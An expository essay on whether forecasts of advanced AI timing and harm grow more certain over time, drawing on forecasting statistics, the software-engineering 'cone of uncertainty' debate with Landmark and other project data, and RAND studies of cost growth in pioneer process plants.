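# Does uncertainty about advanced AI risk narrow as development advances?

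## What it means for uncertainty to narrow

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when AI will reach some level of ability and how much harm it could do then. Governments, AI companies and funders use these forecasts to decide what to do now and what to put off. When they put something off, they usually assume that forecasts will become more certain as the technology gets closer. On this view, a government that cannot tell today how dangerous a future system will be may reasonably wait, because it will know much more once the system is nearly built.

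*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is about AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. According to its summary for decision-makers, the range of estimates has narrowed and the optimistic and pessimistic projections are converging. It also includes a caution that experts may keep disagreeing until developments settle the underlying questions. Both can be true, but they support different plans, because most experts will know roughly what is coming for some time before AGI arrives if the range keeps narrowing, but not if the disagreement lasts until it arrives.

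Deciding later is a good plan only if the people deciding will learn more in time to act on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting on thin evidence may produce useless or harmful policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes the idea from an earlier international report and includes the worst case for waiting, a sudden leap in capability that makes mitigation impossible. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that transparency rules are one way to get information from companies, so a government that demands strong evidence before passing such rules will have less evidence to go on.

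Some writers reject waiting altogether. Writers in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, recommend choosing the policy with the best worst case rather than waiting until costs and benefits are easier to quantify. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are and that AI could pass them without any warning event. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that today's evidence is thin and recommends planning across a broad range of dates. The strength of these arguments depends partly on how forecasts behave as a technology approaches. Checking this requires being clear about what "uncertainty" refers to.

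### Spread, disagreement, error and doubt about existing systems

Uncertainty can mean *spread*, the width of a single forecaster's range of answers. Forecasters often state it as an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the true value is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2060 has a spread of 30 years.

*Disagreement* is the distance between different forecasters' central answers. It is easy to substitute for spread because measuring it takes only one number from each person. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, used surveys from 1969 to 1981 in which American forecasters gave both a single figure and a full set of probabilities for inflation and the growth of national output. Disagreement generally understated how unsure individual forecasters were. The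 working-paper version adds that the understatement was worst at short horizons. This weakens the case for treating convergence as a sign of knowledge when a technology is close to arriving, since those forecasts have short horizons. *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, a study of euro-area forecasters, also found only a weak link between spread and disagreement. Spread depended heavily on the individual forecaster, while disagreement depended more on the survey date.

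Forecasters can come to agree and still be almost as uncertain as before. Suppose one forecast centres on 2035 and another on 2045, each with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the centre) of 10 years. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each forecast has a variance of 100. The variance of the two forecasts pooled together is the average of their variances plus the variance of their centres, or 100 + 25 = 125. If both forecasters move their centres to 2040 after talking, and keep their standard deviations at 10 years, their disagreement disappears but the pooled standard deviation only drops from about 11.2 years to 10.

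*Forecast error* is the gap between a forecast and what then happened. Nobody can compute it for AGI until AGI arrives, so researchers have to look at smaller milestones or at other fields. *Calibration* is measured over many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. A group's forecasts can have a narrow spread and little disagreement and still be badly wrong.

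The remaining kind of uncertainty is about what existing systems can do, so even a perfect forecast of release dates would not reduce it. A developer may finish a model and still not know the limits of its abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* attributes this partly to a shortage of techniques for getting a model to show everything it can do. When a model fails a test, the tester may not know whether the model lacks the ability or the test failed to bring it out. Outsiders know even less because companies do not share all their information, a problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the reasons for the dilemma it describes.

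### When a capability arrives and what harm it does

Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive can narrow separately from uncertainty about the harm it could do. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* treats timing and harm as separate premises in a minimal case for worrying about AI safety. The first is that artificial superintelligence is a matter of time and that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. The second is that the stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. Forecasters can learn a good deal about dates from a steady run of better models, but much less about whether a far more capable system would obey its operators or whether defences against its misuse would hold.

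Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain type of AI system exists by 2035, and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then 2%. Now suppose fast progress raises the 10% to 90%, but nobody learns anything about the harm. Forecasters are now as sure that the system will arrive by 2035 as they once were that it would not, so they are just as uncertain about timing as before. But the chance of catastrophe is now 18%, and the outcome is much harder to predict, because the system will probably exist and forecasters know no more than before about whether it would cause a catastrophe.

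### Why learning narrows a range on average and can still widen it

The intuition that more evidence means less uncertainty comes from simple measurement, but forecasting a new technology is often different. If someone weighs an object *n* times on a scale with independent errors and averages the readings, the variance of the average is the variance of one weighing divided by *n*. In this model, the variance shrinks with each weighing, whether or not the readings agree.

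The general rule is the law of total variance. Let T be the unknown quantity, say the year some capability arrives, and X a piece of evidence that has not come in yet. Then

Var(T) = E[Var(T | X)] + Var(E[T | X]).

The left side is today's variance. The first term on the right is the variance that will remain after the evidence arrives, averaged over everything the evidence might turn out to be. The last term is the variance of the updated central estimate, which measures how far the evidence might shift that estimate. A variance cannot be negative, so the average remaining variance cannot exceed today's. The law does not guarantee any minimum reduction, however. If the evidence could not shift the estimate, the last term is zero and the average variance is unchanged. Some findings can even increase the variance, because the law limits only the average.

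Suppose a capability will arrive in either 2030 or 2060, and a forecaster gives 2030 a 10% chance and 2060 a 90% chance. The standard deviation is the gap between the dates times the square root of the product of the two probabilities, or 30 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 9 years. Then a surprising research result moves the forecaster to 50/50. The forecaster has learned something but is now less sure of the date, because the standard deviation has risen to 30 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 15 years.

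This is consistent with the law. Suppose that before the result came in, there was an 80% chance that it would rule out 2030 and a 20% chance that it would lead to 50/50. (These average to the forecaster's original 10%, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.) The variance before the result is 9² = 81. It has an 80% chance of falling to zero and a 20% chance of rising to 15² = 225, so the average afterwards is 45. The other 36 is the variance of the shifting central estimate, which ends up at 2060 or 2045. The forecaster therefore expects the variance to fall to a little more than half its current level on average, with a 20% chance that it nearly triples.

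Hannart, Ghil, Dufresne and colleagues (2013), in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, coined the term "disconcerting learning" for cases where better knowledge increases uncertainty. They distinguished it from "negative learning", an earlier term for beliefs that move further from the truth. A forecaster can therefore move closer to the truth while becoming less certain. They explain that the usual cause is a surprising but inconclusive finding, and that the risk is greatest when the range of possibilities is lopsided or has a long tail. Further evidence that confirms the surprise eventually narrows the range again. They concluded that the width of the range is a poor measure of progress in climate science. A range can also shrink without any learning, because forecasters copy each other or ignore an awkward possibility.

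### Probabilities of a yes-or-no risk

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, the variance is p(1−p), where p is the probability of "yes". It is zero when p is 0% or 100% and highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. If a forecaster moves from 5% to 20%, the variance more than triples, from 0.0475 to 0.16. In the earlier example, where fast progress raised the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 18%, the variance rises from about 0.02 to about 0.15. Forecasters who start out thinking a risk is small and later become sure it is real will therefore grow more uncertain first, unless their probability jumps straight from low to high.

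A rational forecaster cannot expect their probability to rise or fall on average. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they may hold later; otherwise they should change it now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this to AI risk, arguing that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, for example, should see no more than a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%.

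This property leads to a test of whether a forecaster's changes of mind make sense. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, compare two quantities. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability. *Uncertainty reduction* is p(1−p) at the beginning minus p(1−p) at the end. For a rational forecaster the expected values of the two are equal, whatever the source of the news and however fast it arrives. The proof takes a line. If the probability goes from p to q in one step, movement minus reduction is

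(q − p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q),

and since the forecaster's expected q is p, the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for a whole path.

Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 10%, then 30%, then 20%. Movement is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Uncertainty reduction is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, so uncertainty has grown. Movement and uncertainty reduction should be equal only on average over all the paths the forecaster might have followed, so a difference on this one path doesn't show that the forecaster overreacted.

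An example from Augenblick and Rabin shows how unbalanced a rational path of beliefs can be. A politician is three weeks from an election and will win only by getting through each week without a gaffe. The chance of a gaffe is one in two each week, so the chance of winning starts at one in eight.

| What happens | Chance | Probability of winning, week by week | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
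| Gaffe in week 1 | 1/2 | 12.5%, 0% | 0.016 | 0.109 |
| Gaffe in week 2 | 1/4 | 12.5%, 25%, 0% | 0.078 | 0.109 |
| Gaffe in week 3 | 1/8 | 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.328 | 0.109 |
| No gaffe | 1/8 | 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.328 | 0.109 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | | 0.109 | 0.109 |

If the politician gets through the first two weeks, an observer who fully understands the situation becomes less certain in each of them, then becomes certain in the last week. In half of all cases, the observer becomes certain in the first week and their beliefs hardly move. The movement in beliefs matches the reduction in uncertainty only on average.

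A single path can fail the test, but only if it moves a great deal. Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5, and Augenblick and Rabin can lower that threshold to about 2.07. Reaching even the lower threshold takes at least nine swings between 1% and 50%. There is no corresponding lower limit, so a single path can't show that a forecaster is too stubborn. For a group of paths, Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to run the test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 60 paths like the 10%, 30%, 20% one.

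With enough data, the test can detect excess movement in beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their beliefs moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. In a large sports betting market, price movement came much closer to matching the reduction in uncertainty. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) later used the same method and found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If that holds for AI, we would expect forecasters to overreact to routine model releases and underreact to a real break in the trend.

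The method also works for quantities such as arrival dates, where it compares squared changes in the average date with the fall in variance. This requires knowing the forecaster's spread, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of central estimates, however jumpy, could come from a rational forecaster who faces a wide enough range of outcomes. If someone moves an AGI date from 2050 to 2035 and back to 2045 without ever publishing a range, critics cannot tell whether the moves were excessive. The test also doesn't check whether the forecaster's beliefs are true, so a person who reasons correctly from a false picture of the world will pass it for as long as the final answer stays unknown.

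### Width in years and width in proportion

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gave an 80% interval of 2030 to 2060 for some capability, and that in 2030, with the capability still missing, the interval is 2035 to 2050. Its *absolute width* has halved, from 30 years to 15. But the first interval ran from 10 to 40 years ahead and the second runs from 5 to 20 years ahead, and in both cases the far end is four times as distant as the near end. The *proportional width* has not changed. A hiker who can judge distances only to within a factor of two will also give narrower ranges, in kilometres, on the way towards a mountain, without getting any better at judging distance. (The "cone of uncertainty" in software engineering, a chart of estimates that tighten as a project goes on, shows proportional width.)

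The right measure depends on the decision. A regulator that needs three years to set up a licensing scheme has to measure uncertainty in years, so a 15-year range is more useful to it than a 30-year one. But the time left to use the better forecast has shrunk just as fast.

Even the absolute width of the interval need not shrink while people wait for the event. How it changes depends on the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in the next short stretch of time given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is constant, waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Hall and Wellner (2017), in *Estimation of Mean Residual Life*, give the standard result that the expected remaining wait is then the same however long people have already waited. The variance of the remaining wait also stays the same, and *Variance Residual Life Ageing Intensity Function* (2024) shows that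 the exponential is the only distribution with this property. With a constant hazard, each year that passes without the event moves the whole interval one year later.

Under a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, the hazard rises to a peak and then falls. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) describes this shape in its analysis of how long stored facts stay current. The expected remaining wait first shortens and later lengthens, a pattern that Guess, Hollander and Proschan treat as a separate class of lifetimes in *Testing Exponentiality Versus a Trend Change in Mean Residual Life*. To a forecaster, the event at first seems due, but as the wait continues they increasingly suspect that something is preventing it.

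With a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail, the hazard keeps falling and the expected remaining wait grows linearly with the time already waited. The standard deviation of the remaining wait also grows linearly, as long as the variance is finite. Conversely, *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives a power law of this type from the assumption that expected remaining life is proportional to age.

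The table shows the expected remaining wait in years, with the 80% interval in brackets, for three distributions. They are an exponential with a mean of 20 years, a lognormal with a median of 20 years (and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale), and a Pareto for which the expected remaining wait is half the time elapsed.

| Years waited without the event | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
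|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 (2.1 to 46) | 14 (2.5 to 29) | 5 (0.4 to 12) |
| 20 | 20 (2.1 to 46) | 11 (1.3 to 26) | 10 (0.7 to 23) |
| 40 | 20 (2.1 to 46) | 11 (1.1 to 26) | 20 (1.4 to 46) |

In the lognormal column, the 80% interval initially runs from about 10.5 to 38 years, so its far end is less than four times as distant as its near end. After 20 years without the event, the interval is only slightly narrower in years, but its far end is about twenty times as distant as its near end, and the event could come next year or in 25 years.

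Uncertainty can widen in this way even with a simple distribution. Suppose a forecaster believes the hazard is constant but does not know how high it is, and gives equal chances to an average wait of 5 years and an average wait of 50. The expected wait is 27.5 years, with a standard deviation of about 42. If ten years pass without the event, the probability of the shorter average falls to about 14%. The expected remaining wait rises to about 44 years, and its standard deviation to about 49. Learning which average is more likely has widened the forecaster's uncertainty about the remaining wait.

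All these figures are calculated as if the passing of time were the only evidence. That is a poor description of AI, where new models and measurements arrive every month. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott that forecasts from elapsed time alone. In 1993 the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, and Gott's rule gave 95% confidence that it would last between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. Gott counted such predictions as successes. As the critique points out, anyone could have given an interval that wide without doing any analysis. It is more revealing that the rule gives *Nature* a one-in-twenty chance of lasting more than another 2,337 years.

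## Software projects: do estimates improve as work proceeds?

Software projects are a good test of whether forecasts improve as an event gets closer. Teams often estimate the same project several times, and once it finishes, anyone can compare each estimate with the outcome. Many software engineers would say they already know that estimates improve. They usually picture this as the *cone of uncertainty*, a chart in which uncertainty narrows to a point as the project ends.

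### How an opinion became a research finding

The software engineer Barry Boehm drew the chart known as the cone of uncertainty in his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. Its range at the start of a project was a factor of four either way, so a project that takes a year might get an early estimate of anywhere from three months to four years. According to Laurent Bossavit's *The Cone of Uncertainty* (Leanpub), Boehm described the ranges in a footnote as "determined subjectively" and meant them as 80% limits, so the chart was one expert's judgement of how large forecast errors usually are.

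Later writers took Boehm's ranges for data. In 1990 Luiz Laranjeira described them as the result of an empirically validated study, fitted a curve to them and calculated how much design work a team needs to reach a given level of certainty. Steve McConnell, whose books made the cone of uncertainty famous, cited Laranjeira's paper in 1996 as research on what makes estimates accurate. The website of his consultancy, Construx, then listed the same paper as the theoretical foundation for "the empirical observation" of the cone. Bossavit compares this sequence to a game of telephone.

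In *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty*, McConnell (2010) says estimates range from 0.25 to 4 times the true size when a project is only an idea, and from 0.5 to 2 times once managers have approved a product definition. The range narrows to between 0.67 and 1.5 times when the requirements are complete, and to between 0.8 and 1.25 times after the user interface is designed, about 30% of the way through the calendar. McConnell advises organisations to make no commitments before then. He introduces the principle behind the cone with "research has found", and presents the ranges as the errors of skilled estimators. *The Mysterious Cone of Uncertainty*, a post about McConnell's book on the programming blog Coding Horror, calls the levels of uncertainty "statistically predictable".

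Bossavit also followed up two claims that later work had validated the cone. One, that Boehm and colleagues had tested it on US Air Force projects, came without a citation. The other rested on a NASA handbook for software managers. In *Rubric*, Bossavit objects that the handbook's range at the requirements stage is a factor of 1.75 either way, far from the cone's factor of four. This objection is weak, because four is the cone's value for the beginning of a project. McConnell's values around the requirements stage are 2 and 1.5, and 1.75 lies between them. Bossavit's better objection is that such tables are based on the assumption that uncertainty starts high and falls steadily, so they cannot show a project that stays "90% done" for years.

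### What Landmark's estimates showed

In 2006 Todd Little of Landmark Graphics, a software company, published data in the magazine *IEEE Software* on how the company's estimates of project duration changed from the start of each project to its end. Managers reported on their projects every week and changed an estimate whenever the core team agreed on a new one, about eight times per project on average.

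Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, reported that the range of uncertainty was nearly identical throughout the project, contrary to the usual reading of the cone, in which uncertainty narrows as work proceeds. The errors followed a lognormal distribution, which is skewed.

The lognormal result means that errors are symmetrical in proportion. A project is as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it, but the overrun is larger in weeks than the saving. If the cone is right, with true costs lognormal around the estimate and 80% of them within Boehm's factor of four, half of all projects cost less than estimated, but large overruns raise the average cost to about 1.8 times the estimate. A manager who relies on the chart's symmetry to budget for many projects will therefore set aside too little money.

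The exact size of Little's dataset is slightly uncertain. In *The Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty*, a conference talk, Little describes more than one hundred projects, all for software sold on the market. Derek Jones's reanalysis, *Multiple estimates for the same project* in The Shape of Code, counts 121 completed projects and 882 estimates, or 7.3 estimates per project, a little below the reported average of eight. The discrepancy is too small to affect the findings, but it suggests that people have used slightly different versions of the data.

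All these numbers measure forecast error. The managers gave single figures, not ranges, so nobody knows how uncertain they were or whether they became less uncertain as the work went on.

### Three organisations and three sets of incentives

Landmark's pattern is not universal. Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef of VU University Amsterdam compared its data with forecasts from two other organisations, which they called X and Y. Both had forecast total project cost, whereas Landmark had forecast duration.

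To score a series of forecasts they used the Estimating Quality Factor (EQF), a measure by the software engineer Tom DeMarco. Let A be the final value, T the time the project took, and F(t) the forecast in force at time t. Then

EQF = (A × T) / ∫₀ᵀ |A − F(t)| dt.

The integral is the area between the forecasts and the actual value, so a long-lasting error lowers the EQF more than a brief one. Higher scores are better, and an EQF of 5 means the forecasts were off by an average of one fifth, or 20%, over the life of the project.

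*The rise and fall of the Chaos report figures* (Eveleens, 2009) shows how incentives affect forecasts, using the example of a cyclist on a ride that will take 11.25 hours. The cyclist forecasts the total by adding the time already used to an estimate of the time remaining. After three hours, for example, the cyclist expects 11 more and forecasts 14. If a partner calls to ask how long the ride will take, a cautious cyclist gives a figure that is sure to be long enough, while a hopeful one gives the time it would take if everything went well.

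| Cyclist | Forecast at start (hours) | After 3 hours | After 7 hours | Average deviation | EQF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7 | 14 | 11.5 | 20% | 5.1 |
| Cautious | 10 | 18 | 13 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Hopeful | 6 | 12 | 10.5 | 17% | 5.8 |

The hopeful cyclist gets the best score despite setting every forecast below the honest one, because the honest forecast after three hours was too high. A forecaster can therefore get a good EQF without being honest, so it helps to know whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

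The three organisations resemble the three cyclists. The table gives their "success rates" as the research firm Standish Group defines them in its widely quoted Chaos reports, where a project is successful if it meets its original forecasts.

| | Organisation Y | Organisation X | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 140 | 867 | 121 |
| Forecasts | 667 | 3,767 | 882 (Jones's count) |
| Median deviation from the final value | 12% | 233% | 21% |
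| Direction of errors | Both ways | Mostly too high | Mostly too low |
| Standish success rate | 59% | 67% | 5.8% |

Organisation Y's forecasts were centred on the final cost and converged on it, much like the textbook cone. Organisation X's forecasts did not converge. Their median deviation was 233%, and since a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, forecasts of more than three times the final cost must have been common. Managers there judged projects by whether they stayed within budget, which Eveleens says led to the huge safety margins. A manager who later discovers that a project needs much less money also has little reason to say so because, as Jones points out, the future is uncertain and the spare money may be useful.

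Landmark's forecasts were too low, and only seven of its 121 projects met the Standish definition of success. According to Jones, low forecasts can result when managers are expected to deliver early and cheaply. A new schedule makes them look bad, so they put off re-estimating and hope things will work out. McConnell told the podcast Software Engineering Radio that people use the word "estimate" for a prediction, a target the business would like to meet and a commitment, often in the same conversation. If Landmark's managers were partly recording targets, their errors are weaker evidence of what they knew.

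Ranking the organisations by success rate almost reverses their ranking by forecasting quality. The organisation with by far the worst forecasts has the highest success rate, because a padded budget is easy to meet. Organisation Y's rate falls to 35% if a project must also deliver the promised features to count as a success. Judging whether a series of forecasts reflects learning therefore requires knowing what the forecasters gained or lost by their answers.

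### How a cone can appear without any learning

Even honest forecasts can converge without any gain in knowledge, because an estimate of a project's total duration cannot be less than the time already spent. Jones plots the true duration divided by the estimate. For a project that will take 100 weeks, an estimate made at week 20 must be at least 20 weeks, so this ratio cannot exceed 5. At week 80, it cannot exceed 100/80, or 1.25. In general, the limit is one divided by the share of the project's true duration that has elapsed.

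When managers underestimate, as Landmark's did, this limit alone produces one side of the cone. Jones concludes that the top edge of his plot shows a mathematical bound, and that people who interpret it as growing confidence are mistaken. Eveleens and Verhoef identified the same artefact. It also affects DeMarco's measure, the EQF. A manager who announces every week that the project will finish that day is 100% wrong at the start and right at the end, for an average deviation of 50% and an EQF of 2. Landmark's average deviation of 21% looks less impressive compared with the 50% that this manager achieves without doing any estimation.

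Overestimates have no such limit, so organisation X's estimates could stay far too high to the end. But overestimates do tend to shrink if the estimator honestly adds the time already used to a guess about the rest. Suppose someone always misjudges the remaining work by a factor of two. At the start of the 100-week project, they will estimate a total of 50 or 200 weeks. Halfway through they will say 75 or 150, and at week 80 they will say 90 or 120. Plotted over time, these totals form a narrowing cone, even though the person is no better at judging the remaining work than on the first day.

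This complicates the one apparent success, organisation Y. If an organisation always misjudges the remaining cost by 24%, and spends evenly over time, its average deviation will be 12%, the same as Y's median. Y's forecasters were clearly much better than X's, but neither the shape of Y's cone nor its average width proves that they improved during a project.

The same arithmetic means that Little's finding of an unchanging range of errors cannot hold for total duration right up to the finish, since even the worst underestimate at week 95 is only about 5% off. It can hold for the remaining duration, so a team could be as likely to misjudge the last month by half as it was to misjudge the first year by half. If it does, Landmark's teams knew more of the total duration as work proceeded only because more of it had already passed.

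Error in the remaining time is usually the more useful measure. A manager deciding at week 80 whether to book a product launch cares about the time remaining, as does anyone who has to prepare for an AI system that does not yet exist.

None of this refutes the popular cone, because McConnell claims much more narrowing than the arithmetic requires. When 30% of a project's time has passed, its true duration can be at most 3.3 times the estimate. Someone who still misjudged the remaining work by a factor of four would give estimates between 0.48 and 3.1 times the true duration. McConnell's range at that point is 0.8 to 1.25. If real projects narrowed that fast, their teams would have learned or settled a great deal in the first third of the work. A test of the cone should therefore focus on estimates from that period. Estimates from the last third are nearly useless for this purpose, although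 that is where charts of the cone look most convincing.

Jones expects longer projects to be re-estimated more often, so in a chart that pools many projects, the ones that drag on would contribute more points than the ones that go smoothly. He also notes that the data do not show how much work went into each new estimate. Some may come from a careful review, while others may be the old estimate plus a percentage that the people paying would accept.

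### McConnell's defence of the cone

McConnell responds to such evidence by saying that the cone describes the best result a project can achieve. Skilled estimators on a well-run project may achieve it, but anyone can do worse. On a poorly controlled project, the estimates form what he calls a cloud, which stays wide until the end. McConnell (2007) adds in *Cone of Uncertainty*, a poster for project managers, that a cone that has narrowed will widen again without active control.

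Bossavit treats this as a retreat that McConnell made after Little's article, but the timing is less clear. McConnell calls the cone a best case in a white paper adapted from his book *Software Estimation*, which came out in the same year as the article. Still, the defence makes the cone hard to test, because if a project's estimates fail to converge, a defender can say that its managers controlled it badly. A fair test would have independent judges rate how well each project was run before anyone knew how its estimates turned out, and then compare the well-run projects with the rest. Little's data cannot settle this, because a cloud at one company is what McConnell would predict if that company's projects were badly run.

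In McConnell's account, an estimate varies because the project itself can still turn out many ways, so spending another week on the estimate will not help. He says the range narrows when somebody decides both what the product will do and what it will not do, and widens again if they change their minds. He told Software Engineering Radio that good managers tackle the largest sources of uncertainty first, whereas many teams leave the hardest problems until last.

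He has also collected plenty of evidence that projects usually change while under way. For at least ten years he gave students in his estimation class three minutes to list common events that invalidate estimates. A group of about 20 people typically listed 30 or 40, such as a key colleague leaving, a budget cut that shrinks a team from ten to seven, or a competitor's new feature that the product has to match. According to *Reducing estimation uncertainty with continuous assessment* (2010), managers usually do little to recalibrate an estimate once they have made it. The paper offers a system that continuously adjusts the forecast by comparing it with progress.

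A range of estimates can narrow because a team controls the outcome, as well as because it learns more about the work. A team with a fixed deadline can finish on time by dropping features. Its forecast of the date will then be accurate, but the team will be uncertain which features the product will have.

### What carries over to AI

An AI developer is in a similar position with its own models. It can set a release date and accept whatever abilities the model has by then, or set a level of ability and accept however long that takes. Outside forecasters and regulators don't make these decisions, so they can narrow their estimates only by learning what the developer has decided or by waiting.

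The biggest difference between software projects and AGI development is that software projects have a defined finish. Even so, a manager learns only afterwards that week 80 was 80% of the way through, which is why so many projects can seem nearly done for years. Nobody knows how much of the way to AGI has been covered, and people define AGI differently. A forecaster who adopts a stricter definition will predict a later date without any new evidence about AI. McConnell describes the same problem in ordinary software projects. Without a record of changes, nobody can tell whether a team that estimated 1,000 days of work and used 1,200 misjudged the job or agreed to 200 days of extra features along the way.

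The arithmetic artefact does carry over to AGI forecasts. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040. A forecast made in 2020 could be as much as 20 years too early, but one made in 2038 could be at most two years too early. Someone who said "five years from now" every year from 2020 would be 15 years too early at first, exactly right in 2035, and then up to five years too late. For most of that time, the forecaster would seem to be getting closer to the answer. Project managers plot forecast dates against the dates when they were made, in what they call a slip chart. On this chart, the habit is easy to see because the forecast moves a year later every year. Bossavit recommends collecting slip charts from software projects for the same reason.

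Missing cases distort both records, but in different directions. Landmark's data cover only completed projects. They leave out projects that slipped repeatedly and were then cancelled, so they probably make re-estimates look better than they were. With AI, researchers can score a forecast of a capability's arrival date only once the capability has arrived or the date has passed. If they score only the capabilities that AI has already reached, they select those that came early and leave out overly optimistic forecasts of capabilities that have not yet arrived. Forecasters will then seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

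The software records also cover only cost and time, not harm, and the products' effects were mostly familiar. A manager could misjudge the cost and schedule of an accounting program and still be sure that finishing it late would not endanger anyone. Other fields are more informative about whether experience with a new technology reveals its dangers as well as its timing.

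## Pioneer plants, weapons programmes and climate sensitivity

In 1978 RAND, an American research organisation, began studying why new kinds of chemical and fuel plant kept costing more than planned. The US Department of Energy paid for the work because it hoped to replace imported oil with fuels made from coal and shale, but cost estimates for these fuels had risen for a decade, even after adjusting for inflation.

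### Pioneer process plants

Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected confidential records on 44 plants from 34 companies. Most were pioneer plants, meaning they used some technology unproven at commercial scale. Forty of the plants had usable cost records, with a total of 106 estimates.

Companies tended to blame overruns on inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to change a plant's size or products. Merrow and colleagues found that these factors explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. The table compares estimates with final costs after removing the effects of these factors. The forecast-to-actual ratio is the estimate divided by the final cost, so 0.49 means the average estimate was about half the final cost.

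| Stage of the estimate | Ratios the industry expected | Average actual ratio | Standard deviation | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.60 to 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 7 |
| Early planning | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 18 |
| Project definition | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 30 |
| Design at least 30% complete | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 27 |
| Design nearly complete | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 24 |

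The range of errors in these estimates narrowed as projects advanced, unlike the range for Landmark's software estimates, which stayed nearly flat. For a first estimate of $100 million, final costs within one standard deviation of the average ran from roughly $140 million to $370 million. For a $100 million estimate made near the end of design, they ran from $99 million to $118 million.

Most of this improvement was probably real learning. Software estimates can converge simply because most of the work is already over, but process companies only started buying equipment in earnest after the fourth of these five estimates. By then the average ratio had risen from 0.49 to 0.83 and the standard deviation had halved, with most of the money still unspent. The companies had chosen sites, tested the soil and worked out what equipment they needed. (The exact pace of improvement is uncertain, because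 there were only seven estimates from the first stage and not every plant had an estimate at every stage.)

The estimators were still overconfident. At all five stages, the average estimate fell below the bottom of the range that the industry considered normal. Their ranges and errors shrank together, so a manager could correctly infer from a narrower range that the estimate had improved, even though the range itself was unreliable.

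Merrow and colleagues then looked for what explained the errors. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, had already pointed to new technology, changes to a project and vague plans as causes of error across many types of system. With the plant data, they could put numbers on these causes. Their best-fitting equation was

ratio = 1.122 − 0.0030N − 0.021I − 0.011C + 0.0011D − 0.040P.

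N is the percentage of the estimated cost spent on commercially unproven technology. I is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble impurities caused during development, C is the number of linked process steps, and D measures how detailed the estimate is, from 0 to 100. P measures how vague the plans are, from 2 for a fully defined project to 8 for one with no site and no engineering. The weight on P is 0.064 while the process is still in research and development, and 0.040 afterwards.

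For a six-step plant with half its cost in new technology, an impurity rating of 3 and an estimate of average detail, the equation gives a ratio of about 0.43 when plans are vague (P = 7) and the process is still in development. The ratio rises to about 0.80 once the company has fully defined the project. For a similar plant with no new technology and no impurity problems, it rises from about 0.81 to 1.01. Planning therefore removes most of the error, but the part due to novelty remains when the plans are complete, and the company discovers it by building the plant.

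The equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratios, but this figure probably overstates its accuracy. Merrow and colleagues tried many combinations of factors and tested the best one on the same 106 estimates they had used to choose it. The impurity rating also came from engineers who already knew how development had gone.

It was harder to predict whether a plant would work than what it would cost. A company could know the cost to within about 10% and still not know whether the plant would work. Financial plans usually assumed that a plant would produce 85 to 95% of its design capacity, but 22 of the 43 plants with production records failed to reach 85% in the second half of their first year. Plants that processed solids averaged 49%, against 84% for the others. The standard deviation across all plants was about 30 percentage points, and it did not shrink during the year. Engineers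 usually discovered the design faults they had missed only at start-up, after the company had paid for the plant.

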